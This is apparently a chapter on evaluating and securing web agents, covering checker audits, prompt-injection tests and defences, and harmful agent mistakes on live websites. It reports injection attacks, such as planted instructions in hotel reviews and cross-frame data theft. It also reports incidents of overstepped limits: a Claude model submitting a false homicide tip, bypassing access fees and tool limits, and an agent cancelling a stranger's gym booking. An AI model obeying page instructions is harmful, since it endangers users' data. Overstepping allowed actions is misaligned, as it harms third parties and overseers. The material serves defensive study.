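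Human review can bias a score if it covers only some of the runs. Rechecking only the runs that an automatic judge marked "failure" or "unknown" can raise the score but not lower it. Akkil and colleagues report that Browser Use's developers reviewed runs this way.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues examined 150 runs that scripted checkers had scored as failures. They took 93 from four of the five benchmarks in AgentRewardBench's public collection and 57 from the desktop benchmark OSWorld. They sampled at random within groups so that the runs covered different agents and, on OSWorld, different applications.

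Raters first assigned each run to one of four groups: the agent had really failed, the agent had succeeded and the checker was wrong, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. A task counted as broken if it was impossible, its reference was out of date, or the website or harness prevented the agent from finishing. The raters then chose a cause for the real failures only.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels. Those 104 included all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause. Human agreement or a majority vote decided the final labels for the 104 runs, and the other 46 kept the label the models had agreed on.

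The checkers were wrong about 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of those the agent had succeeded, and in the other 7 the task was broken. Another 5 runs were unclear.

| Benchmark | Runs | Agent had succeeded | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
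| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The errors had different causes. WebArena's checker rejected acceptable answers. Agents on AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web, ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks by error rate. WebArena's five errors in 23 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 42%, and even WorkArena's rate could be as high as 14%.

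**The auditors did not examine any runs scored as successes.** The 15.3% is therefore not the checkers' overall error rate, and it doesn't show that true success rates are higher than the published ones. An audit that checks only failures can only raise scores. In a similar audit of one benchmark, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed the failed runs of a GPT-5.5 agent in four configurations. They found 9 to 14 wrongly failed runs in each, which raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points. In the best configuration, successes rose from 51 to 63 of 165.

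Gan and colleagues did not recheck the 51 runs that had passed. In AgentRewardBench, experts rejected 21% of the runs that WebArena's checker had passed. If the same rate held here, about 11 of the 51 would be failures, which would offset almost all of the 12 corrections.

### Planning errors or harness errors?

Dong and colleagues found these causes among the 122 real failures:

| Cause | Share | Main types |
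|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 39.3% | Repeating an action that had no effect (36 runs), stopping too early (8), missing or wrong checks (4) |
| Planning | 35.2% | Looping without a new strategy (20), violating the instructions (18), relying on a feature that did not exist (5) |
| Execution and grounding | 13.9% | Wrong control or position (9), invalid action details (6), losing earlier information (2) |
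| Other or ambiguous | 11.5% | |

In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

The shares are approximate because the raters often disagreed about causes. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two models reached 0.71 on whether the verdict was right, but only 0.41 on the cause. On the 104 runs that people also labelled, the two human groups reached 0.59 with each other, but only 0.19 to 0.32 with the models. Those runs were unusually difficult because they included every run on which the models had disagreed.

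Han's work on WebFovea seems to point to a different main cause. Many of the agent's apparent reasoning errors began in the harness, for example when misplaced clicks left the model repeating itself. The rules of the audit could hide such faults in two ways. If raters recognised that the harness had blocked the agent, they classed the task as broken, which removed it from the breakdown. Otherwise, they saw an agent clicking repeatedly with no effect and had to choose the earliest failure that made the run unsuccessful. The recordings may not have shown that a coordinate conversion had gone wrong, so these raters would probably have blamed feedback or planning. Han, however, could inspect the code and compare the intended click with the executed one.

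The agents also selected buttons differently. In the audit's web runs, which used BrowserGym, a model could choose a button by its identifier, while WebFovea clicked by coordinates, which left more opportunity for conversion errors. Han was also looking for faults to repair and did not classify a random sample of failures, so "many" can't be converted to a percentage and compared with the audit's 13.9%.

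The harness and the model can both contribute to a failed run. For example, a harness fault may make the first click fail, and the model may then repeat the click instead of trying something else. Fixing either problem might save the run.

The two audits also agree most closely on repetition. Gan and colleagues sorted 102 failures into a different set of categories and found that the most common cause, with 32 runs, was scrolling up and down without learning anything new. Adding repeated actions, repeated searches and navigation loops brings the total to 44, or 43%. In Dong and colleagues' audit, planning loops and repeated ineffective actions account for 46%. How much of this repetition counts as poor planning depends on the categories.

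### Right answers by an invalid route

As the previous section reported, 58% of the correct answers from an early version of WebFovea came from shortcuts such as search engines. The agent went directly to a web address 692 times in 70 tasks. A checker that compares only the final answer would pass every run with a correct answer, including those that used shortcuts.

The competition Han entered had three rules against this. Each action had to follow from the current page, the agent could not use stored answers, and the answer had to come from the specified website. Han removed the agent's ability to enter web addresses and made the harness reject any attempt. In a final test on 24 tasks, the agent reached every final page through the site's own interface.

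The organisers reviewed the runs by hand, but software can check part of the route. WebRetriever's automatic judge, NavEval, uses the network requests, the addresses visited, the actions and the final screenshot. Its verdicts on whether the agent navigated successfully match those of human experts 91.2% of the time. Requiring one particular path would be too strict and would repeat the main weakness of recorded benchmarks. A checker can instead prohibit specific shortcuts and accept any other route.

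Scoring the process and the outcome separately, as Rosset and colleagues do, also helps. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can receive full marks for its process and still fail on the outcome. An agent that buys the right product but adds an unrequested warranty also fails on the outcome, because the user would not be satisfied.

### Using models to audit benchmarks

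Reviewing hundreds of tasks by hand takes a long time. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models do some of this work. Their system, BenchGuard, gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, checking script and software setup, and prompts it to find contradictions between them.

On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers later confirmed. In one task, the instructions specified chemical structures in SMILES, a text notation, but the checker tested for drug names. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified independently. Auditing those 50 tasks cost less than $15.

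Tu and colleagues did not test BenchGuard on web benchmarks, and experts still have to confirm its findings. It could probably detect a WebArena checker that requires an exact phrase when the instructions don't. It would not detect changes to a live website, because it compares the benchmark's files only with one another.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If developers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can estimate the true success rate. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of failed runs that the judge correctly fails. Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 60% of an agent's runs. The correction is

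true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 53%

Counting the runs gives the same result. If 160 of 300 runs really succeeded, the judge passes 152 of them. It also passes 28 of the 140 failures, for a total of 180, or 60% of all runs. The same judge would score an agent that never succeeded at 20%.

To estimate the two error rates, people need to label a sample of both passed and failed runs. The sample should come from the agent and benchmark being tested, because the rates may differ for others. On Fara-7B's Online-Mind2Web runs, the Universal Verifier had 69% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If those rates are used to correct the 71.0% success rate it reported for the GPT-5 agent on WebVoyager, the result is 103%, which is impossible. The verifier may have made different errors on the stronger agent's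 runs. The sensitivity estimate is also uncertain because it is based on few successful runs. The published rates imply only about 17 among Fara-7B's 106 runs.

### Sampling error

A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain and on chance during each run. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

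For a score of 90% on 300 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034, or ±3.4 percentage points, which gives a plausible range of about 86.6% to 93.4%. If two agents both score around 90% in independent tests of this size, the margin for the difference between them is about ±4.8 points, so a three-point lead is weak evidence that one is better. The margins are wider when many tasks share a template, as in WebArena.

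Correcting for the judge's errors also widens the margin of error. A judged score of 60% on 300 tasks has a margin of ±5.5 points. The correction divides this margin by 0.75, which increases it to ±7.4 points. The corrected estimate of 53% then has a range of about 46% to 61%, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly.

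## Protecting the agent from hostile instructions on pages

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the guest reviews of three hotels in Lisbon, and one review includes a line asking any AI that reads the page to mention marmalade in its summary. If the agent complies, the reviewer has carried out a prompt injection, because text on the page has made the agent follow instructions from someone other than its user.

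Hostile instructions on a page can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's text in one input. The harness can label the two, but both arrive as tokens, and the model has to judge from context which sentences to obey. Models learn this distinction in training and usually get it right. Obeying a page that tells the model to mention marmalade is harmless, but the same mistake could lead an agent to forward a private email or change the delivery address on an order.

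### Why browser agents are exposed

A web agent, often logged in to its user's accounts, reads text that strangers wrote and can act on it. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report that Anthropic published in July 2026, calls prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions.

The hostile text can be almost anywhere. In a November 2025 article about its Chrome extension, Anthropic lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts as places where it can appear. One planted text can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to know who the users are.

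Attackers may want to steal data, trigger an action or bias the agent's answer. They may also plant false information that the agent stores and uses in a later task. Images can misdirect visual grounding too. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) altered pictures such as product thumbnails so that agents selected them. The attacks had an average success rate of 91.9%, though the researchers had full access to the models while preparing the images.

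### What the same-origin policy protects

Browsers already have a defence against hostile websites in the same-origin policy, introduced in 1995. It stops a script from one origin from reading or changing content from another, unless the other site allows it. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in a web address, so a bank and a discussion forum have different origins. If a user has both open, the forum's scripts can't read the bank balance. The rule also applies when one site embeds the other in an iframe.

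The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop a user from copying an account number from one tab and pasting it into another. A web agent can do the same on the user's behalf. If hostile text on a forum leads the agent to copy the user's bank balance into a post, the data reaches the forum without any script violating the policy.

Browsers also use site isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate processes. Lee, Keum and colleagues point out that agents often have to work across these boundaries to do their job. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides the system into four zones: the agent's conversation and local memory, the servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. Problems arise when data moves between these zones without adequate controls.

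### Seven agentic browsers tested

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) studied how existing products handle this problem. They built test websites and gave seven browser agents the same requests in late January and early February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its "Agent Mode", which lets it operate pages.

| Browser agent | Read embedded frames from other sites | Typed into a page when the user asked | Read passwords shown as dots |
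|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

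The first four agents could read content from one site and type it into another, so the protection the same-origin policy normally gives depends on how well the model resists injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated on Atlas that an outer page could steal content from a frame embedded in it, and that an embedded frame could steal content from the page around it. Theft by an embedded frame is more worrying, because an advertisement could take text from the email beside it. Theft by the outer page is less useful to attackers, since embedded frames from other sites now rarely contain private information.

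Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not achieve the same theft on the other three products. Those agents met the technical conditions for it but refused when, in a simple test, the user told them to follow the page's instructions. The researchers were not trying to develop sophisticated injections, so these refusals do not show that a better attack would fail.

The safer products were less useful. Firefox gave its model only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. At the other extreme, Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts on a page and inside its embedded frames. Edge's Copilot could read several tabs without asking permission but could not type into any of them.

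Stored conversations could also mix information between sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed animals that a fictional person had named on several pages. Stored conversations could also preserve a false phone number from a fake bank site, which the agent might later give the user after losing track of its source. The page would not need to contain injected instructions, because the agent would only have to accept the page's content as true.

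Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the companies more than 60 days' notice before publication. According to the University of Washington, they had good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. OpenAI declined because the researchers did not have a complete prompt injection attack. That is a fair description of the evidence, but the researchers were studying what the browser would still prevent if an injection succeeded.

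The table describes products as they were in early 2026, and OpenAI has since closed Atlas. Later evidence suggests that the problem was not limited to Atlas. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for unwanted data flows between sites and found that agentic browsers frequently violated the policy, even without an attack.

### How often attacks succeed

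An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If attackers try ten times in each of 100 scenarios and succeed five times, all in one scenario, the rate is 0.5% by attempts and 1% by scenarios. The rate by scenarios also depends on how many attempts the attackers get in each one.

Anthropic's browser test has 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always saw the hostile content, either in a screenshot or as page text. A program checked whether each injection succeeded. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop product, first with no safeguards and then with "auto mode", which scans incoming content and checks outgoing actions. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before acting.

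| Model | No safeguards: attempts | No safeguards: scenarios | Auto mode: attempts | Auto mode: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.8% | 60 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 4.30% | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
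| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 1.01% | 7 | 0% | 0 |

The safeguards nearly eliminated the differences between models. Without them, Mythos 5 followed injections about 30 times as often as Sonnet 5, although Anthropic aims the Mythos line at its hardest technical work. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more resistant to injections. Users don't get the configuration without safeguards, because Cowork always scans incoming content, even outside auto mode.

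These results don't cover Anthropic's newest models, the two announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They also can't be compared directly with the company's older browser test, which gave an attacker 100 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reported that the attacker's success rate in that test was 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

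Results also vary by type of task. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, to test agents that write code and agents that operate a graphical interface. In 40 coding scenarios, turning on thinking lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%. In the browser test, it raised the rate from 17.8% to 31.5%, so a developer can't assume that a setting that protects a coding agent will also protect a web agent.

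In the 14 graphical-interface scenarios, attacks succeeded in 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 with thinking and 0.54% against Opus 5. Scanning incoming content lowered those figures to 5.11% and 0.25%. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in eight scenarios with scanning, compared with seven without it. The extra scenario may be due to chance, but scanning clearly left most of the vulnerable scenarios open to attack.

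A fourth test allows a comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. The attacks come from a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The figures below give the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds.

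| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison and published it with its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable. But Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some, so the conditions did not obviously favour Claude. In the browser test without safeguards, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model and Opus 4.8 the least, whereas in this comparison Opus 4.8 was slightly more resistant than Sonnet 5. The ranking of models therefore depends on the attacks and tasks in the test.

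### Why 15 attempts are not 15 independent chances

In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance, the probability of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁵ = 1 − 0.995¹⁵ ≈ 0.072

or about 7%. The reported figure was 5.5%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because any single-attempt rate that rounds to 0.5% would give at least 6.5%.

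Uneven vulnerability could explain it. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one-tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 0.5%. Fifteen attempts at a vulnerable scenario succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54, so the overall figure is

0.10 × 0.54 + 0.90 × 0 ≈ 0.054

or 5.4%, close to the reported result. Repeated attempts help less than the simple formula predicts because many are wasted on scenarios where the agent never gives in. In the vulnerable ones, a second success does not increase the number of scenarios the attacker has broken.

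The one-tenth and 5% are made up, and other combinations would also fit. Similar attempts could also produce the gap, since they may all fail for the same reason. The pattern also appears with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose single-attempt rate of 3.1% would give about 38% over 15 independent attempts, while the reported figure was 20.0%.

In the graphical-interface test, about 15 of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking, all clustered in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. VentureBeat reports that graphical-interface attacks on the older Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain within 25 attempts.

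In the browser test, 3.70% of all attack attempts against Opus 5 with thinking succeeded, but the rate was about 43% in the 11 scenarios where any succeeded. A user whose task resembles one of those 11 faces a much higher risk than the overall rate, so developers should publish results for each scenario as well as the overall rate.

### Where each defence acts

| Defence | Where it acts | Main weakness |
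|---|---|---|
| Training | In the model, as it reads the page | Gives no guarantee against new attacks |
| Separating instructions from data | In the input the harness builds | The model may still follow text marked as untrusted |
| Scanning incoming content | Between the page and the model | Can miss an unfamiliar injection |
| Checking outgoing actions | Between the model and the browser | A harmful action may look like part of the task |
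| Limiting sites | In the browser or harness | Does not stop harm within a permitted site |

**Training** exposes the model to injections and rewards it for continuing with the user's task. It adds no step when the agent runs, and it can help wherever the agent reads untrusted text. The fall from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 shows how much two models can differ without external safeguards. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that a model's behaviour varies from run to run, so training can't provide the guarantees that a fixed rule in the browser can.

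**Separating instructions from data** makes it clearer to the model which text came from the user. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, which sets untrusted input apart. In the hotel example, the harness would mark every review as page content, but the model could still follow instructions in a marked review.

A stricter approach, called information-flow control, is to track where data came from and enforce rules outside the model. If the harness labels a bank balance as data from the bank's site, an ordinary program can block the agent from typing it into a forum, whatever the model decides. This method is harder to apply to the agent's choices than to text it copies. An agent has to read a page to decide what to click, so untrusted text influences its actions. Blocking every action influenced by a page would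 stop the agent from working.

**Scanning incoming content** means checking each page or tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Anthropic calls its scanners "probes". A scanner can catch text that would have fooled the agent, but it may also flag harmless material, such as a news article about prompt injection.

**Checking outgoing actions** can stop an attack even when the system has not recognised the hostile text. In auto mode, a classifier examines each action the agent is about to take and blocks those that are potentially dangerous. If the user asked for a summary of hotel reviews and the agent tries to open an email account, the mismatch is a warning sign. If the user asked for a hotel recommendation, an injection that makes the agent recommend a worse hotel is harder to detect this way, because the action matches the request. The next section covers a related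 check, asking the user to confirm an action.

Combining these checks helps most when they fail on different attacks. If scanning and action checks each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same attacks. Anthropic designed its two layers to fail independently by having one examine incoming content and the other examine actions. This makes shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

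### Limiting the sites an agent can reach

Limiting which sites an agent can access can reduce the damage even after an injection has fooled the model. The simplest limit is a fixed blocklist, such as the one in Claude for Chrome, which blocks some sensitive categories, including banking sites. This protects the user's bank account, but it also prevents the agent from helping with legitimate banking tasks.

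Google's design for Chrome, which Nathan Parker described for the company in 2025, adjusts the limit to the task. It confines the agent to origins related to the user's request, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent can read some of these sites, and can also click and type on others. In the Lisbon task, Chrome might let the agent read a review site and operate the booking site, but not open the user's email. A hostile review could still affect the choice of hotel, but it could not make the agent send an email unless Chrome added the email site to the set.

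The component that adds sites therefore becomes a target. Google's design keeps it away from untrusted page content, so that text on a hostile page can't directly prompt it to grant access to another site. A second model compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can reject the action. That model receives a description of the action instead of the page, which makes it harder for page text to influence it.

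Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant and how well that decision withstands malicious input. In their tests, Chrome with Gemini still read embedded frames from other sites. The conditions for data theft also still existed in auto browse, although the researchers did not find an injection that worked.

Other researchers have moved the enforcement further outside the model. Wang and colleagues added a form of the same-origin policy to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. They report that it blocked unwanted flows, kept the agent useful and slowed it only slightly. ceLLMate lets websites supply rules for what agents may do on them. Such rules could protect a shop's payment page more precisely than a general rule, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that web developers would have to write them correctly.

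Even a perfectly enforced site limit would not stop every leak, because an agent's ordinary choices can reveal private information. *AgentTell* (2026) studies what a site can infer from these choices when there is no hostile text and the same-origin policy is intact. For example, if an agent reads a user's private calendar and then chooses an appointment time on a clinic's site, its choice reveals something about when the user is free, even though it never copies the calendar. The paper reports leaks of this general kind in tests covering 9,760 sessions and six models. A site limit can reduce them only by keeping the agent from learning the private information before it visits the other site.

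### Injections outside controlled tests

People have planted instructions for AI systems in documents on the public web. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding concealed requests for favourable reviews in 17 research papers on a public archive, apparently aimed at language models that academics used for peer review. These cases show that ordinary authors will insert such text when they expect a machine to read it, although they are not evidence of successful attacks on web agents.

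The security company LayerX also bypassed the safeguards of several commercial AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, June 2026). This is stronger evidence about the products than a test of a model alone, but it was a demonstration by researchers, not a theft from users.

Neither case shows how often agents encounter hostile instructions in everyday use. A laboratory success rate is the chance that an attack works once the agent encounters it. Estimating how many people are harmed would also require knowing how many hostile pages agents visit and what those agents can access.

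### Whether near-zero results mean the problem is solved

After Anthropic published the Opus 5 results, The Decoder suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in the browser. The evidence for this is fairly strong. The attacks came from professionals, the agent always saw them, and none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking and auto mode. Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are harder than real conditions, because the test attackers could optimise against known scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact product configuration and risks detection with each new attempt.

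*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to each defence instead of drawn from a fixed collection. They bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier results had measured resistance to attacks that the defences' developers already knew about. Anthropic cites this paper and warns that static tests can give a false sense of security.

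Anthropic describes its browser test as adaptive, and an adaptive test is more informative than a fixed list of old attacks. But Anthropic does not say whether testers could keep revising their attacks after auto mode blocked them. The classifier may block an attack written to fool the model, but the attacker might then find a version that gets past both. A test that allowed such revisions would be better evidence of how well the complete product resists attacks.

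Public red-teaming also weakens the argument that real attackers get too few attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a large public competition to attack AI agents. The Gray Swan test builds on that competition, using attacks chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker can therefore practise on one model, where repeated failures won't alert the target, and then use the successful attack on another. The low rates for Opus 5 show that such transfer often fails, but some attacks in the Gray Swan test succeeded even against that model.

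The number of scenarios also limits what a result of zero can show. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the situations agents meet, finding none vulnerable would still be compatible with a true vulnerability rate of almost 3%. The 1,290 attempts don't narrow that range to a fraction of a percent, because successful attacks cluster in particular scenarios. The actual uncertainty is greater, since testers chose the scenarios and new attacks may differ from all of them.

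Results from related products are evidence against treating zero successes on one set of attacks as a general guarantee. A commissioned test of 72 scenarios recorded no successful attacks against Anthropic's coding agent in auto mode, but in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) later reported success rates of 60% to 80% in a small trial. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in workplace tasks. Neither result measures the browser product, and PromptArmor sells security services.

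OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Later results show that developers can make known attacks fail almost every time, a large improvement on the browser agents of 2025. OpenAI could still be right, because a complete solution would also have to stop attacks nobody has written yet. When Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which outsiders attack the live model.

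For now, it is safest to assume that an occasional injection will succeed. A user who only wants to compare hotels can run the agent in a browser that isn't logged in to email or a bank, so that an agent misled by a hostile review has access to less. Roesner and Kohlbrenner go further in their paper and recommend avoiding agentic browsers until their security improves. Following that advice avoids the risk entirely, but the user also gives up the tasks for which an agent needs their accounts.

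## Preventing harmful mistakes on live websites

A web agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. It may submit, buy, delete or disclose something its user did not want it to, and this may also harm people who never agreed to deal with an agent.

### The false homicide tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) calls this small, fast model particularly effective at coding and computer use. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about killings.

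According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case", claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the site gave no description of a perpetrator and that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

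Anthropic's instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, making a purchase or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model may have followed every rule it had, because an anonymous tip requires no login, account or payment, and a model could easily decide that a few sentences of text were not "destructive".

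Anthropic says that the model seems to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but that this view may change. The empty contact fields fit that explanation, since a tipster who wanted a reply would have filled them in. But an investigator who received the tip would have had no way of knowing this.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center for vetting. The police found no sign of a breach or compromised data. They did not explain why the tip went to spam, so it is unclear whether a similar one would be stopped again. They stressed that their safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide.

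Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and, according to the police, notified them on 7 October. (A note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October, when the two sides met.) The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Slow detection caused most of the delay, since 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notification passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

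Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

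### Other cases without an attacker

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
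- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool that fetches pages

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a second case involving forms, in which the model submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The cases involving data included a model that queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and that it has notified every government agency involved.

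Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", where the model works around a restriction when it should stop. That description fits the database case but not the homicide tip, where nothing was blocking the model. Training a model to give up sooner would probably reduce the first kind of mistake but might not affect the second.

An agent doing an ordinary task can also harm someone other than its user. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes an agent acting for a gym customer named Bird. Without being told to, it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved Bird from fourth place to third.

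The security company Aikido ran a simulation of the gym's system ten times with Claude Opus 4.6, without instructing the model to exploit anything. The website's interface enforced a one-week booking limit but the API did not, and the model got past the limit in nine runs. The cancellation function did not check who owned a reservation, and the model exploited this in two runs. Ten runs are too few to establish how common the cancellation exploit is, since two out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

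The gym's website probably never showed users a button for cancelling someone else's place. Many sites rely on their pages to keep users within the rules, but an agent that sends requests directly to the server can bypass those pages. Restricting an agent to the visible controls makes it somewhat slower but keeps whatever protection the page provides.

### Why "Submit" looks like any other button

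Suppose a library's search form and a police tip form appear like this in the accessibility tree:

```
Library:
[12] textbox 'Keywords'
[13] button 'Submit'

Police:
[12] textbox 'Information'
[13] button 'Submit'
```

The model's action is click(13) on both pages. On the first page, the click fetches a list of books, while on the second it creates a record that a police officer may have to read. The agent will never observe the officer's inbox. The model has to infer the difference from the words around the button and from its general knowledge of the world.

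The feedback after the click doesn't reveal the mistake either. A tip form typically displays a thank-you message, so a harness that checks whether the page changed reports that the action worked. If the agent's task was to fill in a form, a model judge would probably pass the run too. The AgentRewardBench experiments found that such judges are poor at noticing side effects.

A harness can inspect each request before it leaves the browser, and the request's method can help show whether a click will change anything on the server. The browser normally fetches pages and search results with a GET request, which under web standards should not change anything there. It normally submits orders, messages and tips with a POST request. The method is an imperfect guide, because some sites use POST for searches and some links use GET to unsubscribe a user or confirm an appointment.

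### Sorting actions by their consequences

Before choosing controls, a developer can sort the agent's possible actions by whether anyone can undo them, whom they affect, and who has the authority to approve them. The table does this for a few common actions.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who is affected | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter a list of hotels | Yes, at once | The user | The original request |
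| Save an unsent draft | Yes, by deleting it | The user | The original request |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | Yes, until the deadline | The user and the hotel | An instruction to book, with a price limit |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Usually not | The user and fellow travellers | Approval of the final price and terms |
| Enter a passport number on a site | No, because the site now has it | The passport holder | The holder's permission for that site |
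| Send a message or post a review | Not once someone has read it | The recipients and anyone named | Approval of the exact text and recipients |
| Delete a shared file | Only if the service keeps a copy | Everyone who uses the file | Permission from the file's owner |
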